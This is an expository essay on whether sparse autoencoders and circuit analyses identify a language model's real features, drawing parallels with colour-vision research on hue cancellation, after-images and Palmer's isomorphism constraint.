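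In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) raised agreement between seeds by replacing the encoder with a procedure that finds the best combination of features separately for each input. Agreement was 17.6 per cent higher for directions and 35.9 per cent higher for activations than the average across six standard autoencoders. On artificial data, where the true features were known, methods whose runs agreed more also tended to recover those features better, with correlations of 0.90 for directions and 0.99 for activations.

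Choi and colleagues rightly avoid concluding that a stable feature is a real one. In an image model, a standard autoencoder had one feature for beer bottles and similar objects, while their method had separate features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. If each method reproduced its own features from every seed, analysts would know that both methods were reliable, but not which one matched how the model represents beer.

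### Whether larger dictionaries converge

Researchers also choose the dictionary's size, and the evidence about its effects conflicts. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 features. When they added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one, some improved the reconstruction because the smaller dictionary had missed them altogether. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the one with 768 had no equivalent.

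They also trained a further autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, and it broke many of those features down into simpler ones. The "Einstein" feature became a combination of features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E, among others. They concluded that no dictionary size gives a complete list of features that can't be broken down further.

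In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defended the idea of basic features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They proved that if activations are sparse combinations of basic features, and these features combine freely enough, no dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly would need at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also proved that, under further conditions, larger dictionaries should recover more of the basic features, starting with the most common.

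The first theorem doesn't apply to the blue square because the example fixes the proportions of blue and square. If the two always occur with equal strength, one combined feature can replace them. But if an input can be strongly square and only faintly blue, the combined feature can't reproduce both strengths, and the dictionary needs separate features. Whether the theorem applies to a language model depends on how freely the model's features vary, which nobody can check without already knowing the features.

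But researchers can test the theory's predictions. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70 per cent of the directions in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. One feature, for words starting with "a", faded as the dictionary grew and more specific features replaced it, but it returned in the largest dictionaries.

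This is the best evidence so far that something in these models constrains the list, and it weakens the earlier view that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely. It does not establish the strong feature hypothesis, because about 30 per cent of the directions had no lasting match and the embedding models may differ from the language models in the other studies.

### Dead salmon and random directions

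In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they made, so some were bound to look significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from this study and recommends an equivalent control for neural networks, repeating the whole analysis on a network with random weights. Sutter, Minder and colleagues did this with their alignment maps.

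In the most common test of sparse autoencoder features, a language model writes a description of a feature and then uses it to predict when the feature will be active. Sparse autoencoders fail this control on that test, because features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can still score highly, as Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed. But stability did distinguish the trained GPT-2 from the random one, since a large set of features recurred across seeds in the trained network and almost none did in the random network.

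Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a different control. They kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones:

| Test | Directions kept near random | Fully trained |
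|---|---|---|
| Variation captured by the reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from individual features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These directions were not entirely random, though. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to about 37 degrees, which gives it a component perpendicular to the original direction that is 0.6 times its length. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the autoencoder captured only 0.58 of the variation, and editing scores fell to around 0.6. So training finds better directions, but the usual tests barely detect the improvement once the directions can move a little. Korznikov and colleagues present their result as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

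They also showed that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, four types of autoencoder each captured about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them common ones.

### Several useful dictionaries

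Dictionaries can still be useful. Paulo and Belrose describe the features from an autoencoder as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try dictionaries of several sizes and use whichever suits the task. For example, removing information about Einstein from a model may require a feature for Einstein, while a broader feature may be better for studying how the model generates text about scientists in general.

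On this view, both dictionaries in the example correctly describe the activations, because "blue square" converts into "blue" and "square" without losing anything. The dictionaries conflict only if one analyst claims that her features are the units the network itself computes with. Interventions might help settle that claim. If later layers react the same way to a change from blue to red whatever the shape, that would favour separate features for colour. But the reconstruction score, which the autoencoder was trained on, has no bearing on the claim.

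The practical defence also makes it hard to interpret a missing feature. If a dictionary has no feature for deception, the model may not represent deception, or training with another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced the feature. The Supreme Court feature shows that a clear feature can be missing from one run.

### What an analyst may claim

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong, each of which needs a different remedy:

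- Estimation error is variation from one seed, data set or setting to another. Repeating the analysis reveals how large it is.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when an autoencoder has to build a curved pattern out of straight directions. The analyst needs to permit other kinds of explanation.
- Non-identifiability is the problem of the exclusive-or networks, which calls for tighter restrictions or new interventions instead of more data.
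- A mismatch between measurement and claim occurs when the analyst measures one thing and reports another, for example by measuring how well a description predicts a feature's activity and reporting that the model uses the concept.

The variation in Mahale's experiment probably comes partly from estimation error and partly from the choice of metric. Different metrics measure different things, so two analysts who use different ones may both be right about what they measured.

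Joshi and colleagues concentrate on the mismatch between measurement and claim. They sort claims into three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Associations concern what occurs together, interventions concern what changes on average when someone alters the activations, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case. For example, after a chatbot has complied with a harmful request, one might ask whether a certain change to its activations would have made it refuse that very request. Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. For common methods, this has the following consequences:

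| Evidence | What the analyst may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An autoencoder reconstructs a layer well | The layer has a sparse description in these features | Whether other features would do as well |
| A description predicts when a feature is active | The description fits the feature's activity | Whether the feature affects the output |
| Removing a circuit changes the behaviour | Removal has this effect on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only such circuit |
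| Adding a direction makes the model refuse | The direction gives some control over refusal | Whether the model itself uses it to decide |

Counterfactual questions, the highest level, ought to be easier to answer for networks than for people, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one change, whereas a doctor can't go back and treat the same patient differently. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun answers the counterfactual question, because the researcher must also specify what stays fixed.

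A pilot study compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of a verb such as "encodes" or a definite article, as in "the circuit". This estimate is rough because it depends on how the researchers ranked common verbs. Some authors may also have meant these words more loosely, but readers who take them literally will believe more than the evidence supports.

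The wording matters more when a claim has legal weight. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. Mahale sees interpretability as an obvious source of such material and proposes a test for using it. The provider lists all the defensible ways to do the analysis, runs them, and files the most common statement only if it accounts for a large enough share of the results.

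The GPT-2 statements fail this test. The most common one had a share of 41.1 per cent, below the 80 per cent required by the most lenient standard Mahale considered. Even the simplest explanation for an affected person, which had only two possible versions, reached 72.9 per cent. Providers may still be able to comply with the Act, since none of the passages Mahale quotes requires a circuit. But a provider who files a circuit should report how many other defensible analyses would have led to the same statement.

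Passing the test would not show that a statement is true or even informative. A provider who could justify using only circuits of 10,000 connections would pass, because all 2,067 of them led to the same statement. But random circuits of that size also always agree with one another.

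## Colour matches and the dispute over how colour is encoded

Analysts of GPT-2 have no independent standard for judging their circuits and features. Vision scientists seem better placed, because people can tell them how a stimulus looks, and these reports don't come from the scientists' theory. But two quite different colour codes lead observers to make the same adjustments when they add light until a hue disappears. For decades, researchers treated this kind of report as evidence of how the brain encodes colour.

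### Three receptors or two opposed pairs

Hermann von Helmholtz and Ewald Hering argued about colour vision in the late nineteenth century. Helmholtz, building on Thomas Young's work, held that the eye has three kinds of receptor, each most sensitive to a different part of the spectrum, and that every colour sensation is a mixture of three basic ones.

Hering observed that orange looks both reddish and yellowish, but that no colour looks both reddish and greenish, or both bluish and yellowish. He therefore proposed an opponent code, in which one channel encodes the difference between red and green and another encodes the difference between blue and yellow. The red-green value can't be positive (red) and negative (green) at once, which would explain why nobody sees a reddish green.

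Each account was partly right. The retina has three types of cone cell, L, M and S, named after the long, medium and short wavelengths they are most sensitive to. Belsten, Frady and Olshausen (2026) recount in *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* that researchers later found cells that respond to differences between cone signals, both in the retina and in the relay station between the eye and the cortex. These findings left open which code the brain relies on when a person judges a colour.

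### Adding light until a hue disappears

In the mid-1950s, Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich set out to measure Hering's channels. In their hue cancellation experiment, an observer looks at light of a single wavelength. If it looks reddish, she adds green light until no red is left, and the amount of green she needs is a measure of how red the light was. If it looks greenish, she adds red light instead. She then cancels any yellow with blue, or any blue with yellow.

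Repeating this across the spectrum produces two curves, one for red and green and one for yellow and blue. Each is positive at some wavelengths and negative at others, as the sensitivity of an opponent channel would be. Jameson and Hurvich concluded that they had measured two such channels. *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo, 2023) quotes an influential textbook that credits the experiment with making opponent colours a central idea in vision science.

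To see what the observer's adjustments reveal, suppose that a light produces cone signals of L = 0.6, M = 0.3 and S = 0.1. A simple opponent code replaces these with two differences and a sum:

- L − M = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
- S − (L + M)/2 = 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35
- L + M = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9

The opponent code loses no information. Half the sum of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6, which is L, and half their difference is 0.3, which is M. Adding 0.45 to −0.35 gives 0.1, which is S. The opponent code is a change of basis, so two lights that match perfectly in either code, with all three values equal, also match perfectly in the other.

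Cancellation works the same way. Suppose a green light adds (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) to the cone signals and a blue light adds (0.1, 0.1, 0.6). An observer with a receptor code reaches grey when the three signals are equal, and an observer with an opponent code reaches grey when both differences are zero, which is the same condition.

| Stage | Receptor code | Opponent code |
|---|---|---|
| Original light | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.35, 0.9) |
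| After adding the green light | (0.8, 0.8, 0.3) | (0, −0.5, 1.6) |
| After adding the blue light | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0, 0, 1.8) |

Both observers need exactly one unit of each light, and the same is true of any code that is a reversible linear function of the cone signals. Let x be the cone signals for the original light, and let B be a matrix whose columns are the cone signals for the green light, the blue light and white. An observer whose code is T has Tx in place of x and TB in place of B. The amounts c that make up the original light are then

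$$c=(TB)^{-1}(Tx)=B^{-1}T^{-1}Tx=B^{-1}x$$

T cancels, so the amounts depend only on the cones and the lights. In the example, c is (−1, −1, 0.9), which means the original light equals 0.9 units of white minus one unit each of green and blue. Adding one unit of each therefore turns it grey.

### Networks that leave their input unchanged

Vila-Tomás and colleagues tested the experiment on artificial observers whose colour code they knew. Each was an identity network, which outputs the same three numbers it receives. For every wavelength, a computer adjusted the amounts of four cancelling lights to bring the network's response as close as possible to its response to grey. The lights had the wavelengths used for one of the original observers: 475 nanometres (blue), 500 (green), 580 (yellow) and 700 (red).

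They ran the experiment with three colour codes: the red, green and blue values of a digital image, which are not quite a linear function of the light; the cone signals; and an opponent code based on Jameson and Hurvich's own model. All three produced curves very similar to the human ones, although two of the networks had no opponent channels.

The curves did depend on the cancelling lights. When Vila-Tomás and colleagues tried other combinations from across the spectrum, the curves moved further from the human ones, with a similar pattern of errors in all three codes. The classical lights gave the best match or came very close to it. The researchers also calculated the curves directly, treating the cancelling lights as the axes of a new basis, and the classical lights again gave the best match.

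The curve's opponent shape comes largely from the procedure. The experimenters pair a red light with a green one and count one as positive and the other as negative, so the curve changes sign whatever the observer's brain does with the signals.

The research began when artificial networks with clearly non-human colour codes surprised the researchers by behaving like people in a hue cancellation test. The identity networks, which have learned nothing, support the explanation that the test forces this result. Without them, the result could easily have been taken as evidence that training on visual tasks leads networks to process colour as people do. They serve as a control, like the untrained language models in the tests of flexible alignment maps.

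The study shows that the curves are not enough to infer an opponent code, but it doesn't show that the brain lacks one. Vila-Tomás and colleagues consider recordings from opponent cells the strongest evidence for opponent coding, and they think statistical arguments about natural colours are also better evidence than hue cancellation. The matches leave the code underdetermined, but they give no reason to think it is indeterminate, since other evidence can bear on it.

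Similarity ratings might distinguish two codes that colour matches cannot, because the codes agree on which colours match exactly but disagree on how different other pairs of colours are.

### Hues that look unmixed

Jameson and Hurvich's observers judged when a light had stopped looking reddish or greenish, even if it still looked yellow or blue. Vila-Tomás and colleagues instead gave their networks a grey reference to match, and consider the difference unimportant. The change doesn't affect their point about the curves, but it leaves out the observers' reports of how the light looked, which might be evidence for one code over another.

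The unique hues are the shades of red, green, blue and yellow that people describe as pure, meaning that they don't look like mixtures of other colours. Unlike a match, the judgement that a hue is unmixed seems to pick out particular axes. A light with cone signals (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) has a value of zero for L − M, but it doesn't stand out in the receptor code. If observers consistently said that such a light was neither reddish nor greenish, it would be natural to suppose that L − M was the channel behind the judgement.

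The known opponent cells support an opponent code in general, but not the one Hering proposed, because they have the wrong axes. They compare L with M, or S with the other two, and Belsten and colleagues report that, apart from red, the unique hues often lie between these axes instead of along them. The unique hues also aren't always opposite each other. For example, a straight line from unique red to unique green doesn't pass through grey.

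*Neural mechanisms of color encoding in macaque V1 at the center of gaze* describes recordings from 595 neurons in the first visual area of the monkey cortex. Of these, 110 were tuned to colour, and their preferred hues clustered around an axis from blue to orange and in the green part of colour space. Blue and orange are not one of Hering's pairs. A Hering-type code could still exist elsewhere in the brain or be spread over many neurons, but attempts to find one have so far been inconclusive.

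The reports are also open to doubt. According to Belsten and colleagues, tests of whether the unique hues differ from other hues have been inconclusive. In one line of work, people could describe colours as mixtures of teal, lime, orange and purple. If an observer can use that set as well as the usual one, her descriptions may reflect the words the experimenter offered her. The choice of red, green, blue and yellow would then resemble the choice of cancelling lights.

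### Six colours from natural images

Belsten and colleagues offer a reason these four hues might be special after all. They calculated the cone signals for more than 200 million pixels from 503 photographs of natural scenes, then looked for an efficient way to describe those signals.

The first step was principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated axes along which data vary. It produced the sum of the cone signals, the difference between L and M, and the difference between S and the other two. These are close to the axes of the known opponent cells, as a smaller study had already found.

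After rescaling the axes so that the data varied equally along each, they found that strong colours were more common than in a normal distribution, and more common in some directions than in others. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur, is zero for a normal distribution. It was 27.0 along the L − M axis, 4.3 along the S axis and −0.6 for brightness.

To find the preferred directions, they used sparse coding, the older method on which sparse autoencoders are based. The dictionary was a short list of colours, none of which could be used in a negative amount, so red and green needed separate entries. When the dictionary had six entries, they were red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

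The six-item model also reproduced some features of how colours look:

- It never used red and green together to describe a colour, nor blue and yellow, although nothing in the model forbids it. Using both would have increased the sparsity penalty.
- The opposed pairs did not lie on straight lines through grey.
- Red and blue covered a wider range of hues than green and yellow, as they do when people rate how much of each colour they see.

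But the list had six items because the researchers chose that number. With four items, the directions were red, yellow-green, and a black and a white that both leaned towards blue. Adding a fifth gave blue. With seven, black split into a brown and a dark bluish purple, and with eight, black returned and a violet appeared. Belsten and colleagues singled out the six-item model because it matched the unique hues. The dictionaries of language-model features had the same problem.

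Still, once the six colours appear, they mostly persist in the longer lists, and similar colours emerge when the model is trained on each of the five image collections separately. Belsten and colleagues also compared their list with one based on the axes of the opponent cells and one based on teal, lime, orange and purple. Theirs described the colours more accurately and with smaller amounts. This advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because training had minimised both the error and the amounts for their list but not for the others. The main finding is that the minimum lies near the unique hues.

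Different standards of efficiency lead to different codes even with the same photographs. Requiring the channels to be uncorrelated gives the axes of the opponent cells, while requiring a sparse code, in which each colour needs only a few ingredients, gives something like Hering's list. The brain could use both at different stages, as the model of Belsten and colleagues assumes. But the photographs show only that a sparse code would suit our surroundings, and researchers still have to find one in the brain. Belsten and colleagues don't expect this to be easy, because such a code might involve whole populations of neurons instead of single cells.

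### After-images and tired channels

After-images seem more promising, because they come from a change inside the visual system. Anyone who stares at a coloured patch for about 20 seconds and then looks at a grey surface will briefly see a different colour there. In *Chimerical Colors* (2007), a chapter of his book *Neurophilosophy at Work*, the philosopher Paul Churchland used this effect to defend the proposal that experiences of colour simply are patterns of activity in opponent cells.

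His model, based on Hurvich and Jameson's, has three output cells. With all signals in per cent, and B for the brightness of the background, their activities are

$$A_{\text{green/red}}=50+\frac{L-M}{2},\qquad A_{\text{blue/yellow}}=50+\frac{L+M}{4}-\frac{S}{2},$$

$$A_{\text{black/white}}=50+\frac{L+M+S}{6}-\frac{B}{2}$$

Each cell rests at 50. It tires when a stimulus holds it above that level for long, and builds up a reserve when a stimulus holds it below. A strong red raises the green/red cell to 95, and fatigue gradually lowers it by 40 points to 55. When the observer then looks at grey, which would normally produce 50, the tired cell produces only 10, the value for green, so she sees a green after-image.

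One of the model's stranger predictions is that an observer who stares at yellow and then looks at a black surface should see a blue as dark as black, which no real surface could be. Churchland invites readers to try this with his colour plates. He tested 280 of the 2,809 possible combinations of stimulus and background on himself and found the model strikingly accurate.

Fatigue is a kind of natural intervention on one variable of the code, so in principle it can show which code is in use, which colour matches can't. Suppose the cone signals are again (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If fatigue halves L, the signals become (0.3, 0.3, 0.1). If it halves the difference L − M and leaves the other opponent values unchanged, they become (0.525, 0.375, 0.1). The colour of an after-image could therefore reveal which channels were fatigued.

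Churchland's main prediction doesn't take advantage of this, however. In his model, fatigue always pushes the after-image to the point directly opposite the original colour, on the other side of grey. If the fatigue is k times the original colour's distance from grey, the after-image is

$$\text{grey}-k\,(\text{colour}-\text{grey})$$

This formula gives the same colour in any code that is a reversible linear function of the cone signals. Cones that lost sensitivity in this way would produce the same after-images as opponent cells. The conference abstract *Is human color perception complementary or opponent* makes a similar comparison with real observers. Their after-images lay on the opposite side of grey from the original colours. The abstract attributes this to a linear loss of signal in the cones, with no role for opponent cells.

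Churchland had considered fatigue in the cones as an explanation and rejected it for three reasons. After-images occur in moderate light, which doesn't strain the cones. Opponent cells signal with rapid electrical spikes, so they use more energy than cones and should tire sooner. He also thought the observed colours fitted fatigue in the opponent cells much better.

The last reason is the one that measurements can check, and Christoph Witzel (2025) did so in *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*. His model of the cones divides instead of subtracting. For each type of cone, the after-image signal is

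$$\frac{\text{grey}-\text{colour}}{\text{colour}}$$

If cones adapt by division rather than subtraction, the after-image should have a different hue, and that hue should shift as the original colour becomes stronger. Suppose that grey produces a signal of 0.5 in every cone and the observer stares at a colour with signals (0.6, 0.5, 0.25) in the L, M and S cones. Subtraction gives after-image signals in the proportion −0.4 for L to 1 for S. Division gives −0.17 to 1, so the S cones, which the colour stimulated least, contribute relatively more. For a colour half as far from grey, the proportion is still −0.4 to 1 under subtraction but becomes −0.27 to 1 under division.

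In Witzel's first experiment, 31 observers stared at each of eight strong colours and then picked the closest of nine comparison colours. The after-images of red, yellow, green and blue fell in the ranges people called blue, purple, pink and brown. Under Hering's pairs, they would have been green, blue, red and yellow. Another 52 observers did a similar test with 24 colours. In another experiment, ten observers adjusted the hue and strength of a patch to match after-images of 72 colours. The cone model's predictions of how far each hue would depart from the exact opposite correlated at 0.88 with the average adjustments. A final experiment, with five observers, confirmed that the after-image's hue shifts with the strength of the original colour.

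This is strong evidence against Hering's pairs. Their average error was 34 degrees of the colour circle greater than the cone model's in the eight-colour test and 26 degrees greater in the 24-colour test. The case against the axes of the known opponent cells is narrower, because their error was only about 5 degrees greater than the cone model's in the first test and half a degree greater in the second. That case rests more on the systematic pattern of the departures and on the strength of the after-images, which those axes predicted poorly. Witzel points out that after-images look roughly opposite to the original colours, which may be why Churchland's own checks went so well.

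Physiological evidence also supports Churchland. Zaidi, Ennis and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Locus of Color Afterimages*, recorded from the cells that carry signals out of the retina, many of which compare signals from different types of cone. After a long colour stimulus, these cells responded to grey with a rebound that averaged 42 per cent of their maximum response, and the researchers concluded that such adaptation could account for after-images. Witzel accepts the rebound but thinks it only prolongs a signal whose colour the cones have already determined. Both sides' measurements could be correct, since signals from adapted cones pass through these cells.

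If Witzel is right, Churchland's argument loses its main support, but that wouldn't confirm the receptor code. After-images would show that adaptation happens in the cones, but they would reveal little about the code that later stages use, and nobody disputes that the cones come first. Colours outside the normal range don't settle the dispute either. Ordinary light that stimulates the M cones also stimulates the L cones, so tiring one type can create combinations of signals that ordinary light never produces.

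### Colour units that researchers can remove

Researchers studying human vision have to find situations that happen to tire one channel, but in an artificial network they can remove the channel directly. Two lights with cone signals (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) have opponent values (0.3, −0.35, 0.9) and (−0.3, −0.35, 0.9), so removing the L − M channel makes them identical. Removing any one of the three receptor signals leaves them different. If a network confuses these two lights after losing one unit, that unit can't be carrying a single receptor signal.

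*A Critical Analysis of Color Neurons in Vision Models (2026)* uses removal in this way, along with artificial colour stimuli, the categories of natural images to which a unit responds, and changes to the input. The study requires an interpretation of a unit to be complete, falsifiable and relevant. Interpretations of five units in three image-recognition networks met all three criteria. Some of these units became more active in response to a certain part of the spectrum, some became less active, and some had two preferred ranges.

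Earlier work relied more on what makes a unit active. *Color in Visual-Language Models (2025)* studied CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. It measured a unit's colour selectivity by how much the unit's activation falls when the 100 image patches that activate it most are turned grey. By this measure, a unit that responds to ripe tomatoes could score as highly as one that responds to red. Artificial stimuli such as plain red patches help to distinguish the two because they contain no tomatoes, and removing a unit shows whether the network uses it.

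This is better evidence about a basis than any colour match. If the network processes a unit separately, that is a reason to treat the unit as one of the network's real axes, and no such reason applies to a direction chosen by an analyst. But five units are a tiny selection from three large networks. They show that some units have a clear role in colour processing, not that the networks encode colour mainly through such units. Other units may carry the same information.

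The same ambiguity returns when researchers look only for axes. *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications (2026)* describes two studies of image generators in which researchers fed plain coloured images to the part of the model that compresses pictures. In Stable Diffusion, Arias and colleagues found an axis for intensity and two opponent axes for hue. In FLUX, Pach and colleagues found a space organised by hue, saturation and lightness, and used it to change the colours of generated objects.

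These descriptions may differ only in their coordinates. A colour at 0.3 on one opponent axis and 0.4 on the other lies 0.5 from grey at an angle of 53 degrees, and that distance and angle serve as its saturation and hue. An engineer can steer colours with either pair of coordinates. But Arias and colleagues also tested grey patterns and found that one of their two hue axes carries information about shape, so even an axis that looks purely chromatic on plain patches may encode more than colour in real images.

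## Colour similarity and what it leaves open

Similarity ratings cover colours that look different as well as colours that match, so they can distinguish between some codes that colour matches support equally.

For example, an observer might compare a light with cone signals (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with two others. Light A, (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), has the L and M signals swapped, and light B, (0.6, 0.3, 0.6), has a stronger S signal. The straight-line distance from the original light is 0.42 for A and 0.5 for B in the receptor code, but 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B in the opponent code from the previous section. An observer who judges by distance would therefore find B more different from the original in the receptor code and A more different in the opponent code.

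Similarity ratings can help us choose between colour codes only if we know how the observer turns distances into ratings. Even then, some codes remain equally supported, because rotating or reflecting the whole space doesn't change any distance. A complete set of distances may also not determine which colour belongs at which point.

### Putting the names back

Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue lie evenly spaced in that order around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are then 1.41 apart and opposites are 2 apart. Now suppose we have only these distances and must work out which name belongs to which point. There are 24 ways to assign four names to four points, and eight of them reproduce the distances. "Red" can go to any of the four points, "green" must go opposite it, and "yellow" can go to either of the two remaining points. The eight relabellings are the four reflections and four rotations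 of a square, including the rotation by 360 degrees, which leaves everything in place.

Uneven spacing rules out most of them. The table shows the distances when red and yellow each move 15 degrees towards the other, and when yellow alone moves 30 degrees towards red.

| Pair | Even spacing | Red and yellow both move | Only yellow moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yellow–green | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
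| Green–blue | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Blue–red | 1.41 | 1.59 | 1.41 |
| Red–green | 2.00 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Yellow–blue | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Labellings that fit | 8 | 2 | 1 |

When both hues move, only one pair is 1.00 apart, so the names "red" and "yellow" have to stay on that pair, but they can be swapped if "green" and "blue" are swapped too. When only yellow moves, only the original labelling fits the distances. The more symmetrical the colours are, the more labellings fit.

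### Palmer's isomorphism constraint

In 1690, John Locke imagined two people whose colour experiences are reversed relative to each other. Both learned to call tomatoes red and grass green, so nothing they say reveals the difference. In *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, a chapter based on his 1999 article, the psychologist Stephen Palmer works out which reversals would go unnoticed.

He starts with a person who sees the rainbow in reverse order. On the colour circle, this is a reflection about an axis through 550 nanometres, the middle of the visible spectrum. She sees purple where others see red, and cyan where others see yellow. She would still agree that red is more like orange than like green, because a reflection preserves distances. But she would disagree about which hues look unmixed (the unique hues). Samples that others call orange, purple, cyan and yellow-green would look pure to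 her, and those they call red would look like a mixture. A reversal that this test also fails to detect has to turn unique hues into other unique hues, and on the circle only the eight relabellings above do that.

Colours also differ in lightness and saturation, which makes the space less symmetrical. Strong yellows are lighter than strong blues, so a person whose yellow and blue had changed places would call blue the lighter of the two, unless her black and white had also changed places. Palmer concludes that three reversals might still escape detection:

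- red with green
- blue with yellow, together with black with white
- all three pairs at once

Palmer considers the exchange of red and green the most plausible, because there is a known way it could happen. Some colour-blind people have the M pigment in their L cones, and others have the L pigment in their M cones. A person who inherited both conditions would have the two pigments swapped, and could distinguish red from green as well as anyone. He thinks such people should exist, although nobody has found one. The claim that red would look green to them also assumes that later cells respond to the type of cone a signal comes from and have not adjusted to the pigment inside it.

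Even these people might be detectable through colour words. English has common words for orange, purple and pink, but none for yellow-green, blue-green or light green. If the words reflect something uneven in colour experience, someone with red and green exchanged should find the vocabulary odd, because orange looks to her the way yellow-green looks to others. Similar mismatches would make the other two reversals detectable too. Palmer doubts that the effect would be easy to detect, since a lifetime of using the words could hide it. His count also assumes that the unique hues differ from other hues, and the evidence for this is inconclusive.

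So far, both people have had the same set of colour experiences and differed only in which light produces which one. Palmer then drops this assumption. Another person's colour experiences might be of a completely different kind, or she might have none at all. Her behaviour would still be the same if whatever she has in their place stands in the same relations. Mathematicians call a one-to-one mapping that preserves relations an isomorphism. Palmer's isomorphism constraint is the conjecture that behaviour can specify experience only up to isomorphism. If so, behaviour can establish that red is closer to orange than to green, but not what red is like.

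He compares this to duality in geometry. In plane projective geometry, for instance, any two points lie on exactly one line, any two lines meet at exactly one point, and every theorem stays true if one swaps the words "point" and "line". The axioms describe how points and lines are related but leave open what they are.

An uneven colour space can rule out that your red is my green, because swapping them would change the distances between colours. Your whole set of colour experiences could still differ from mine, though, because a different set could have exactly the same distances.

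Palmer thinks a hypothetical drug, "invertacillin", could get slightly further by swapping the pigments in a person's M and L cones. A person who took it would presumably report that blood now looked green and grass red. She could compare this with her memory of how things looked before, but the experimenters would learn only how her two experiences are related. To apply the result to someone else, they would have to assume that people with the same biology have the same experiences, and that the experimenters had identified every biological factor that matters. Palmer thinks the chances of completing such a programme are vanishingly small.

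### Replies to Palmer

The journal also printed replies to Palmer's article, and some denied that experiences differ in ways behaviour can't reveal. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argued that nobody can coherently describe two different sets of experiences with exactly the same relations. If he is right, such a pair is logically impossible, and the relations determine the experiences.

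Viger (1999) reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. Palmer had used a thought experiment about a "colour machine" to argue that a system could have the human structure without human experience. Viger replied that a machine with the full structure would have to be far more complex than Palmer's. Viger also argued that the brain actively produces experience through processes that science can study, so there is no passive observer inside it to notice a difference that those processes didn't produce.

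Viger thought his argument supported functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays, whereas Harrison thought his own argument made functionalism's prospects worse. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999) adds that the constraint is no problem for functionalists, who argue for the same limits. It also holds that the nature of a colour experience depends on relations to things outside the colour space. For example, if red has some special link to warmth or alarm, a person whose red and green had been swapped might associate those feelings with the wrong colour, even if all her colour ratings were normal.

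In *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, Lockhead and Huettel (1999) accepted the barrier between one person's experience and another's, but thought that it applies to all knowledge and becomes less distinct as theories get stronger. They found the same relations between the colours of ordinary pigments as between the illusory colours that people see in flickering black-and-white bars, and took this as evidence that people with similar bodies have experiences with the same structure. Palmer can also accept that conclusion.

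A later reply, *Color, qualia, and psychophysical constraints on equivalence of color experience* (2004), addressed his worry that small biological differences might change experience unnoticed. The wavelengths that people pick as unique hues vary remarkably little, except when their eyes absorb light very differently. In people with normal vision, small differences in cone pigment hardly affect these choices. So the brain seems to process colour in a standard way, and minor differences between brains may not affect how colours look. This makes it more reasonable to assume that similar people have similar experiences, but a sceptic could say that the unique hues, too, are only positions in a structure.

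In *On qualia, relations, and structure in color experience*, Palmer (1999) continued to argue that experiences have intrinsic qualities beyond their relations. More ratings can't settle his disagreement with Harrison, since both expect the same ratings from everyone. They disagree about whether the relations fully determine the experiences. Palmer thinks they don't, while Harrison thinks no rival set of experiences exists, which leaves nothing to choose between.

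### Meaning as a place in activation space

A similar question arises about the content of a neural network's states. Churchland, whose model of after-images appeared in the previous section, proposed that a state's content is its position in the space of possible activations, so that nearby points have similar contents. In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two states can occupy similar positions only within the same space. Two spaces are the same only if their dimensions stand for the same things, and deciding whether they do means comparing contents, which is the problem the theory was supposed to solve.

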